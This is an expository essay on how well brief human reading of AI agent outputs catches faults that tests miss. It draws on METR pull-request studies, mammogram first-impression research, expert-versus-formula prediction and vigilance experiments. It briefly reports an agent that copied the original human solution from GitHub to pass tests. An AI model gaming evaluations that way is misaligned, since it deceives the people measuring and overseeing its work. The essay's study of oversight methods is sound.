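# Brief human inspection of complete AI agent outputs: what it catches, what it misses, and how to schedule it

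## What brief holistic inspection is and how to measure its value

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run code or browse the web. Most of agents' finished work goes through checks with criteria set in advance, such as software tests, scoring rubrics and classifiers. Sometimes a person also does a brief holistic inspection, which means reading the work quickly, without a checklist, and saying whether anything looks wrong. This is slower than a test and misses a good deal, so its value depends on what it adds after the other checks have passed and how much of the person's time it takes.

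METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives an example of what such a reading can find. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, gave an agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores as several units. The agent's code passed all 26 of the project's human-written tests for this function, which the agent never saw. A person then read the code and found that it worked but was wordier than necessary, did not use an existing library function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR judged that the project could not accept the change as written and estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The core of the change is under a hundred lines, which someone who knows the library could read in perhaps five minutes.

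A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, the visible reasoning, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The finished output is what the agent hands over, which here is a pull request, a proposed code change that awaits review before it joins the main code. What the agent says in the transcript about the result can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a run by telling the user the flight is booked, which is true only if the database holds a reservation.

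Brief holistic inspection is a quick human look at a whole transcript or finished output that ends in an overall judgement and uses no fixed list of criteria. In a structured check, software or a person applies criteria written down beforehand.

### Brief, holistic and whole

That definition has three parts that are easy to confuse but can vary independently: how long the inspection takes, whether the reader works from a list, and whether the reader inspects a complete piece of work or one step in it.

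The review in the case above was itemised, although METR presents it as a holistic judgement. The reviewer checked each pull request for five failure modes, such as missing documentation, and passed it only if it had none of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review that was closer to holistic. Four maintainers of open-source projects read 296 agent-written pull requests as they would any other, taking their usual time, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They picked a reason from a short list when they asked for changes, but they judged each pull request as a whole.

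Many agents also stop to ask the user before they run a command or alter a file. The user checks quickly and without a list, but checks only a single action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Checking a single action can also be slow and itemised, as when a bank clerk works through a written procedure before releasing a payment.

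Evidence about step-by-step approval may not apply to reading whole outputs. Approval fatigue, for example, comes from a stream of small requests, and a person who reads one finished report a day may not tire in the same way. Reading only the finished work also has a weakness that step-by-step approval lacks, because the reader comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that someone has to judge actions while the agent is running because some are irreversible.

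### Gate and discovery

A person can read an agent's output as a gate, to decide whether to accept or reject it. They can also read it for discovery, to learn which kinds of faults the agent produces so that someone can look for them properly.

The same METR exercise includes an example of discovery. While checking for cheating, the reviewers noticed that in several runs the agent had found the original human solution on the code-hosting site GitHub. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task setter did not intend. Tests could not have revealed it, because a copied solution passes them. The reviewers discarded those runs, then checked all the other runs on the same tasks and found a few more cases.

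A low hit rate (the share of faulty items that a check flags) is a much bigger problem when inspection is used as a gate than when it is used for discovery. Suppose a reader notices 40% of faulty outputs. If inspection is the gate, the other 60% get through, and reading later outputs more carefully does not recover them. The same hit rate may be enough for discovery. If the same kind of fault appears in five of the outputs the person reads, and each gives a 40% chance of noticing it, the chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Noticing it once is enough to write a test for it and run that test on every output. This calculation assumes that the five chances are independent, which is optimistic, because a reader who does not know that a certain thing is wrong will miss it all five times.

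Anthropic says that reading transcripts builds a feel for how agents fail and catches subtle faults that automated checks miss. Its list of drawbacks includes patchy coverage, tired reviewers and a lack of clear numbers. These drawbacks are serious when inspection is used to approve outputs, but fairly mild when it is used to discover problems. The case against human review in *The End of Code Review* (2026) likewise bears more on approval than on discovery. The paper proposes replacing the human approval step with automated agent checks and keeping people for high-risk changes, novel design choices and code where a named human must answer for the result. Even if it is right about approval, somebody still has to find out what the automated checks fail to look for.

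### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying "faulty"

A reader who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reader flags. A third quantity is prevalence, the share of inspected items that are faulty.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the senses, uses the first two rates to separate two things about the reader. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart faulty and sound work look to that person. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before saying "faulty". With hit rate H and false alarm rate F, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

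d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A batch of AI work often has so few faults that the observed hit rate is 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of items without faults.

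The split matters because the hit rate can fall for two unrelated reasons, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain for long monitoring tasks in *Beyond detection rate*. If the reader gets worse at telling good outputs from bad, hits fall and false alarms rise. If the reader only becomes more reluctant to report problems, hits and false alarms both fall. The remedies differ, and the hit rate alone is not enough to identify which problem has occurred.

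The criterion can also shift while the hit rate stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation included about its own checking. The reviewers caught about 99% of the errors or more at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the detail increased. The direction of this effect may not carry over to human reviewers, but measuring only the errors caught would miss such a shift in them too.

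### What the other checks missed

The value of inspection depends on its conditional catch rate, which is the share it finds of the faults that the other checks miss. A good d′ is not enough to show that inspection is worth having, because the reader may be good at finding faults that the tests find anyway.

If tests catch 30 of 50 faulty outputs and a reader shown all 50 would notice 20, the reader's hit rate is 40%. Those 20 could all be among the 30 that the tests caught, in which case the reader adds nothing. If they are instead the 20 that the tests missed, the two checks together catch everything. The hit rate is the same in both cases, but the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the tests' misses that the reader catches, is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

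Reading therefore adds value when it catches defects that the tests miss. There is some reason to hope that it does, at least when the agent writes its own tests. *TinyMonOS* (2026) documents the defects in an operating system that an agent wrote. Many were silent, meaning that they triggered no error message or failed test. In one case, the agent's compiler mishandled a multiplication, so programs computed the wrong position in an array. Nothing failed, because the code that wrote the array and the code that read it used the same wrong position. A test of that kind checks only that the two pieces of code are consistent with each other. A human reader has an independent idea of what the code should do, but this helps only if they read the part that handles the multiplication.

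### A thousand outputs

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. The tests catch 30 of these and flag no sound output. A reviewer then looks at the remaining 970, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

The reviewer finds 8 faults (40% of 20) and raises about 48 false alarms (5% of 950), so about one flag in seven is right. Twelve faulty outputs still get through. If the same reviewer had seen all 1,000 outputs, with the same two rates, about three flags in ten would have been right. The proportion is lower after the tests because they reduce the prevalence of faults from 5% to 2%, and at 2% even a small false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than hits. This calculation is optimistic because it keeps the hit rate at 40%, while people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

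The 40% is close to one measured rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks with a coding agent and planted in some tasks a silent defect that the supplied checks would miss. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. This is a conditional catch rate, because it covers only defects that had passed the checks. It varied widely by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another, where a billing program ignored refunds. Participants could also run the code and question the agent, so a quick read alone might catch fewer defects.

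The 5% false alarm rate looks optimistic. METR mixed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged into the ones maintainers reviewed, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If all 47 were sound, the false alarm rate was 32%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in the example. That rate is probably too high, because asking for changes is a milder verdict than "faulty". A past merge also doesn't prove that a change is sound. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that nine of 30 merged performance fixes brought no significant gain on the main workload or slowed it down. Another person's approval is therefore a weak ground truth for measuring hit rates or false alarm rates.

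How common faults are depends heavily on what counts as a fault. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. In METR's 2026 study, roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standard for merging, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. A reader who cares only about defects that cause trouble later may therefore read twenty or more outputs to find one, while a reader who cares about style and documentation will find a fault in about half.

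### Net value

The expected net value of the inspection is then:

(faults caught × cost of a fault) − (false alarms × cost of a false alarm) − cost of the reading time

Suppose it takes five minutes to read an output and a colleague needs 20 minutes to clear up each false alarm. These figures are invented but plausible. Reading 970 outputs then takes about 81 hours, and clearing up 48 false alarms takes another 16. That makes 97 hours for 8 faults, or about 12 hours per fault. This is far too long for the fault in the string function, which takes 15 minutes to repair, but it could be worthwhile for a billing system that ignores refunds.

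The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.4. The table holds that sensitivity fixed and varies only the criterion, assuming, as is usual, that the evidence from sound work and the evidence from faulty work follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Faults found (of 20) | False alarms (of 950) | Flags that are right | Hours per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
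| 1% | 18% | 3.5 | 10 | 1 in 4 | 24 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 48 | 1 in 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 71% | 14 | 190 | 1 in 14 | 10 |

The cautious reader in the top row has the most credible flags and is the worst bargain, because the 81 hours of reading are spent either way. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule for the best threshold. A reader should flag an output once the evidence is β times as likely to come from faulty work as from sound work, where

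β = (sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and each cost is the difference between the wrong call and the right one. By this rule the 5% reader behaves like someone for whom a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Yet with the hours assumed here, reading all 970 outputs does not pay at any threshold unless a missed fault costs about ten hours, which is thirty false alarms. If the inspection is worth doing at all, then, this reviewer ought to flag more freely. The formula leaves out one thing that pulls the other way: colleagues who find that 13 flags in 14 are wrong may stop following them up.

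## Experiments on expert first impressions and holistic judgement

An experienced reader might sense that a piece of work is wrong as a whole without finding any particular fault in it, and so catch what the other checks miss. Radiology offers the most direct test of this idea, because researchers can control how long an expert looks at an image and compare the expert's verdict with a biopsy.

### Half a second with a mammogram

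In the standard experiment, a radiologist sees a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for half a second or less. A blank outline of the breast then replaces it, and the radiologist rates how abnormal the image seemed. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) summarises an influential set of results in which radiologists' sensitivity, d′, was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after 2,000, while people without medical training stayed at chance. But when the radiologists viewed an image for 500 milliseconds and then clicked where they suspected the abnormality was, they did no better than random clicking.

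A d′ of 1 means that, given one abnormal and one normal image, the radiologist would rate the abnormal one higher about 76% of the time. Many studies report this probability as the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With normal viewing time, experts reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3, or an AUC of 0.96 and above, so nobody proposes replacing normal cancer screening with a glance. A first impression is of interest only if it picks up something that careful reading misses, and whether it does depends on where the signal comes from.

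The signal behind an expert's first impression may be local, meaning that the expert notices a suspicious spot at first glance and then looks towards it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites eye-tracking work in which radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of cancers within the first second. If this is all that happens, the impression is just the start of a search, and a thorough search would reach the same spot anyway. The signal may instead be global, meaning that the expert responds to the texture of the whole image, much as anyone can tell a street from a beach in a flash without picking out a single object. A checklist of things to look for would not capture a global signal.

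Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested whether radiologists could detect a global signal of cancer in images that didn't show the lesion. Radiologists who saw one breast for half a second reached a d′ of 1.16 when it contained a cancer, and 0.59 when they saw only the patient's other breast, which showed no sign of disease. Small patches of tissue with no lesion, each about an eighth of a breast, gave values between 0.33 and 0.40. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, included old mammograms from women whose cancer only appeared at a later screening. Even when experts looking back could find no sign of cancer in the old images, 20 of 23 radiologists rated them as more abnormal than normal ones more often than chance would predict.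 The effect was small, with a median AUC of about 0.56, compared with 0.81 for visible cancers.

The evidence for a local signal comes from Carrigan and colleagues' own experiment. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 images of single breasts, half of which contained one mass. Masses are hard to see in dense tissue, and after 250 milliseconds the readers' d′ for dense breasts was only 0.44. But when they did detect a mass there, they clicked inside it 11% of the time, compared with 4.4% for random clicks. In fatty tissue, they clicked inside it about 35% of the time. Many of the remaining clicks landed just outside the mass. For the dense images, lucky guesses could account for all the cases in which readers detected a mass without knowing its position.

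The two groups used different abnormalities, which may explain much of the disagreement. Carrigan and colleagues' abnormal images all contained a localized mass, while the earlier ones included tissue distortions with no clear edge. There are probably both local and global signals. Radiologists can locate a mass quickly, but a local signal cannot explain why they do better than chance on a breast that contains no lesion.

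### Adding the impression to a detailed reading

Combining a first impression with a detailed reading should outperform the detailed reading alone if the impression draws on information that the reading does not use. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) tested this twice.

In the first experiment, 19 radiologists rated 60 cases, 19 of them cancers. They saw each case for half a second and later read it under normal conditions, without knowing that the cases were the same. The average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpse and 0.90 for the normal reading. Among the cancers, a radiologist's two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Among the normal cases the correlation was 0.24, which suggests that a bad first impression sometimes contributes to a false alarm. Multiplying each radiologist's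 two ratings raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two radiologists.

In the second experiment, 53 radiologists rated 80 other cases after seeing each for half a second: 20 cancers, 40 benign abnormalities and 20 normal images. The radiologists' average rating had an AUC of 0.76, and a deep learning program that scans the image patch by patch had an AUC of 0.79. Combining the ratings with the program's score gave an AUC of 0.88.

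This is about as large a gain as one could hope for. If two sources of evidence are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best combination of them has

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

AUCs of 0.79 and 0.76 correspond to d′ values of 1.14 and 1.00. Together they give a d′ of 1.52, or an AUC of 0.86. The measured AUC of 0.88 is slightly higher, but with only 20 cancers the difference is well within the margin of error.

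However, the 0.88 relies on averaging 53 people's impressions, more than any clinic or software team is likely to have. When the researchers added only one radiologist's impression at a time, the program improved with 34 of the 53 radiologists, and the average gain was about 3%. The first experiment also didn't compare the glimpse with a second normal reading, which might have helped as much or more, because almost any second rating cancels out some of the noise in the first. A quarter to a third of the images showed cancer, far more than in real screening, where radiologists miss more cancers because cancer is rare.

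The impressions are also very noisy. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. The median reader's two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.52, where 1 means identical ratings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between different readers was 0.31. Averaging all 39 readers' ratings for each image raised the correlation between the two rounds to 0.96. The averaged rating therefore reflects a stable property of the image, but a single reader's rating measures it unreliably. This noise explains part of the near-zero correlation in the 2021 study, although a reliability of 0.52 would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.7.

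The images in the same study came in four equal groups: visible cancers, normal images, and two groups of older images from women whose cancer was diagnosed later. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, on average 11 were visible cancers and 2 were normal. Among the 20 rated least abnormal, 5 were visible cancers and 4 were normal, close to the 5 of each expected from picking at random. A strong sense that something is wrong is therefore evidence of a problem, but the lack of that sense is almost no evidence that nothing is wrong. If the same holds for agents' outputs, a quick look can justify flagging an output but not approving it, so it is better suited to discovering problems than to deciding which outputs pass.

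### What more time adds

Anyone reading an agent's report would need longer than half a second, so it matters whether first impressions improve with more time. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021), 16 radiologists saw each image for 500 milliseconds, and another 11 looked for as long as they liked. The researchers told the second group to go by their gut feeling and not to search for abnormalities. This group took about 5.5 seconds per image, compared with more than two minutes for a routine screening examination. One measure, d′, was somewhat higher without the time limit, but the AUC was not reliably different. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

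Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, showed participants each image twice, first for 500 milliseconds and then for 2,500. The 13 experienced participants did better on the second viewing, but the 13 inexperienced ones did not. The researchers fitted a model that splits performance into a graded sense of the whole image and an all-or-nothing discovery of a particular spot. Among the experienced participants, only the discovery part clearly grew. This result depends on the model's assumption that the two processes affect confidence ratings differently, and each participant saw only 40 images. Still, both studies suggest that the impression forms almost at once and that extra time helps mainly when the expert uses it to search. Someone who spends five minutes on an agent's code change is therefore mostly searching, and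 the mammogram results provide little evidence about how well that search goes.

### Expert judgement against formulas

Much older research is far less favourable to overall judgement. It compares clinical prediction, where an expert considers a case and forms an opinion, with mechanical prediction, where a fixed rule turns the facts into an answer. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies on predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people, and clinical psychologists reacted to this with hostility.

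William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 psychological and medical studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). As *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* explains, they counted a prediction as mechanical only if others could reproduce it fully without an expert's interpretation. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts' were in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. How experienced the experts were made little difference.

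Meehl allowed for an exception, now called the broken leg case. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data behind it. The GitHub solutions that METR's reviewers noticed are similar, because they made the agent's test scores worthless.

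But people often see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and both kinds of error are equally bad. Overruling it then helps only if more than half of the overruled cases are among those 10. A person who detects errors with a d′ of 1, about what radiologists achieve from a glimpse, can barely reach that threshold. If they are so cautious that they overrule only 1% of the correct answers, they catch 9% of the wrong ones, so for every 100 cases they correct about one error and create about one. If they overrule more freely, they make things worse. Overruling the formula for a real broken leg still helps, because one hardly ever occurs in a case where the formula is right. A vague unease is better used to send the case for a closer look, since a false alarm then wastes some time but doesn't cause a wrong decision.

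### Noticing and combining

People may be good at noticing relevant facts but poor at combining them, which would reconcile the two literatures. A person can notice a relevant fact that nobody thought to include in a formula. But people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and often give them the wrong weights.

Hillel Einhorn's *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972) compares experts' overall judgements with their ratings of separate features. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rating nine features of each slide and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings did predict survival once Einhorn combined them statistically. The pathologists had noticed relevant information on the slides but lost it when they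 formed an overall judgement.

Inconsistency explains only part of that loss. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* compares experts with simple formulas that imitate them, which removes day-to-day variation but keeps the weight each expert gives to each piece of information. The formulas were more accurate than the medical experts in some studies and less accurate in others, so making a person's judgement consistent does not reliably improve it.

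Research on predicting reoffending is more mixed. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* reports that unstructured judgement does worse than formulas, but that professionals who rate a fixed set of items do about as well as a formula if their ratings are then combined mechanically. In a few comparisons, the professional's own final rating did better than the mechanical total, which is limited evidence against the idea that people always combine facts badly.

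The 2021 mammogram study fits the idea quite well. Each radiologist must also have had a first glimpse of the image during the normal reading, yet their ratings of the cancers showed no trace of the half-second impression. A crude multiplication combined the two better than the radiologists had.

There is much less evidence that people are good at noticing things nobody told them to look for. Einhorn's pathologists worked from a fixed list of nine features, so his study does not test this, and the broken leg is only a thought experiment. Prisons and probation services are the natural place to look for evidence, because staff there may override a risk score they think is wrong, but *Betting Against the Odds* describes that power as "largely understudied". For now, it is sensible to have the reader of an agent's output write down what they noticed and how worried they are before they see the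 other checks' results, and to let a rule agreed in advance decide what happens next. Decisive facts, such as a copied solution, can have their own rule.

### How reliably people judge whole essays

Essays are closer to agents' outputs than X-rays are, and teachers have long argued over how to mark them. A reader marking holistically gives one overall grade, while a reader marking analytically scores several criteria, such as organisation and grammar, and adds up the scores. An open-source maintainer who accepts or rejects a whole pull request makes the same kind of holistic judgement.

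Holistic marking without agreed criteria can be very inconsistent. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers from six occupations to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, using whatever standards they liked. About a third of the essays received all nine grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, which happens to match the agreement between radiologists after half a second. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007) and concluded that rubrics make marking more reliable, especially if they are analytic and specific to the topic. Some of that agreement has a drawback, because a rubric also leads markers to ignore the same things.

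Another way to get agreement is to keep the overall judgement and collect more of them. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.31, five readers reach 0.69 and 20 reach 0.90. The formula assumes that the readers' errors are independent. It predicts 0.95 for 39 readers, close to the 0.96 that Gandomkar and colleagues measured in 2023.

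Comparative judgement applies the same principle to an easier question, which is which of two essays is better. After many comparisons, a statistical model gives each essay a quality score, chosen so that the difference between two scores best predicts how often one essay beats the other. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) analysed 49 such exercises and found that an essay needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison covers two essays, so ranking 100 essays with a reliability of 0.70 takes roughly 600 comparisons, or 50 hours of reading at five minutes per comparison.

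This is too much work for routine approval of agents' outputs, but it could be reasonable for deciding which of two agents writes better reports, because only the averages matter for that comparison. Even high reliability would not show that the judges are right. If a fluent report with an invented figure impresses every judge, adding judges will only make the wrong ranking more stable.

### What carries over to transcripts

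The mammogram results depend on the expert seeing the whole image at once, which isn't possible with some medical images. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* points out that radiologists scroll through a three-dimensional scan slice by slice, and that no single slice can supply a global signal about the rest. A transcript is more like such a scan than like a mammogram, because someone who reads the first ten pages has no impression of page 200 and has to build an overall view from memory.

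A few features of an agent's work are visible at a glance, such as a change to forty files for what should have been a one-line fix, or the same error message repeated down the screen. These may well give an experienced programmer a useful first impression, but they are also easy to count automatically, so a structured check could cover most of them. A glance may also not help the reading that follows. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 250-millisecond preview of a mammogram did not help radiologists who then searched the same image.

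Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle. Carrigan and colleagues' readers had an average of 22 years' experience with mammograms, and nearly all of them read more than 3,000 cases a year. Raat and colleagues' untrained participants performed at chance even with unlimited viewing time. Radiologists can also learn from biopsies and later screenings which images showed cancer. Few people have read thousands of agent transcripts, and fewer still have learned which of the runs were faulty. Agents also change as developers replace one model with the next. Programmers' trained feel for human-written code may mislead them here, because careful comments and tidy formatting suggest that a human author also took care over the logic, while an agent can produce both around code that does not work.

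The design of the 2021 study carries over to agent outputs more easily than its results do. Several readers could each spend a minute on outputs that had passed the tests and rate from 0 to 100 how suspicious each one seemed. Other people, without seeing the ratings, would then audit every output thoroughly. If the faulty outputs had received higher ratings than the sound ones, the impressions would contain information that the tests lack. For some of the outputs, readers should spend a second minute on ordinary searching instead of giving an impression. The mammogram experiment lacked this comparison, and searching is the realistic alternative use of the reader's time.

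## Experiments on attention, fatigue and rare faults

A person who reads agents' outputs one after another is mostly searching for faults. In search tasks, people miss more targets after a long time on the same task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss more when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Both can affect the same reader, but a break helps only with tiredness, because faults are just as rare afterwards.

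### Time on task

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that imitated the job and reported the results in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). People watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. People missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each of the other three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance.

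Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Some think constant monitoring drains mental resources, which lowers sensitivity. Others think watchers learn how rare the signals are and adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. A third view is that watchers' minds wander, and they take in nothing during these lapses.

Lapses can be recognised because someone who isn't paying attention misses obvious signals as well as faint ones. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They varied the strength of the signals and compared the beginning and end of a session for 99 young adults. Sensitivity fell, the criterion for reporting a signal became stricter and lapses became more frequent. Much of the older evidence cannot separate these causes. If watchers hardly ever raise a false alarm at the start, the false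 alarm rate can barely fall, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Unlike the signals in the clock test, text stays available, so a reader whose mind has wandered can reread the paragraph. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a medical image remains on the screen until the expert moves on.

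Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied about 1.2 million women's mammograms in English screening centres, where two people read each batch. For some batches, the second reader read the images in a different order so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This did not increase the number of cancers they found, and the detection rate did not fall during a batch. The batches were fairly short, so the results may not apply to a full day of reading. Still, the clock test probably exaggerates the decline for someone reading finished reports. It is a closer match for someone approving an agent's actions as the requests pop up.

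The ability to stay attentive is only weakly related to the ability to find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a 15-minute vigilance test and a search in which one display in ten contained a target. The correlation between the two scores was 0.29.

### Why people miss rare targets

In a simulated baggage search that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The task was artificial, so *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) repeated it with X-ray images of real weapons and luggage. The miss rate rose from 18% to 40% when weapons were rare.

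Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal workload, where only a few women in every thousand had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than double the rate in the experimental session.

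Detection gets much worse when targets are rarer still. Players of a baggage-screening game caught 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The full analysis, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

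These figures are for individual kinds of item, and finding many of one kind does not necessarily help people find another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a search in which a water bottle appeared on 44% of trials and a gun on 1%. The frequent bottles did not reduce the number of guns people missed. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one, as when a common tool made people better at finding a rare tool. Someone who constantly finds missing documentation in agents' code may therefore be no better at noticing a rare security hole.

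Eye tracking shows that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, so they are more likely to stop before reaching the target (reviewed in Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). If they do reach it, they get there later, take longer to recognise it, and more often look straight at it without reporting it. A common model explains these results with one threshold for how long people search before giving up and another for how much evidence they need before they say that an object is a target.

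Haste also explains some misses. Fleck (2007) argued that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit, and that they catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including their own, did not reproduce this result. Chen and Howe interpret the evidence to mean that such slips matter in simple searches but much less in difficult ones. This explanation matters little for a person writing a verdict on an agent's report, who has plenty of time to correct a slip.

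It is reasonable to flag outputs less readily when faults are rare. Take a reader with a d′ of 1.4 for whom misses and false alarms are equally harmful. At the best threshold, this reader would flag 76% of faulty outputs if half of all outputs were faulty, but only 2% if one in 50 were. Real searchers do not reduce their flagging nearly that much. The prevalence effect is harmful in cancer screening because a miss there does far more harm than a false alarm, and the same is true for an agent's more serious faults.

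### What feedback does

The most complete evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search in which 1% to 30% of displays had a target and one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

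The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

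People who read agents' outputs seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so they may become less cautious about reporting faults than people in these laboratories. In experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, the shift toward caution disappeared without feedback, for both experts and novices. But the radiologists in the hospital experiment got little immediate feedback and still missed far more cancers. They already knew from years of practice that cancer is rare. Someone who knows that an agent is nearly always right may become cautious in the same way, with or without feedback.

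Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to decide whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. A reader of agents' reports could similarly start flagging clumsy wording once serious errors become rare.

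That is one of the few experiments here that used text. In another, *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people process 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest, so the prevalence effect extends to at least some reading tasks. The other experiments on vigilance and the prevalence effect in this section used letters, pictures or moving pointers rather than code.

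### Slower searches and second readers

*Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* tested whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early, by warning them whenever they answered "absent" too quickly. The warnings slowed those answers by about 0.7 seconds, but people still missed 40% of weapons at 2% prevalence. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that showing people which parts of a display they haven't looked at doesn't help either. A minimum reading time for agents' outputs is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

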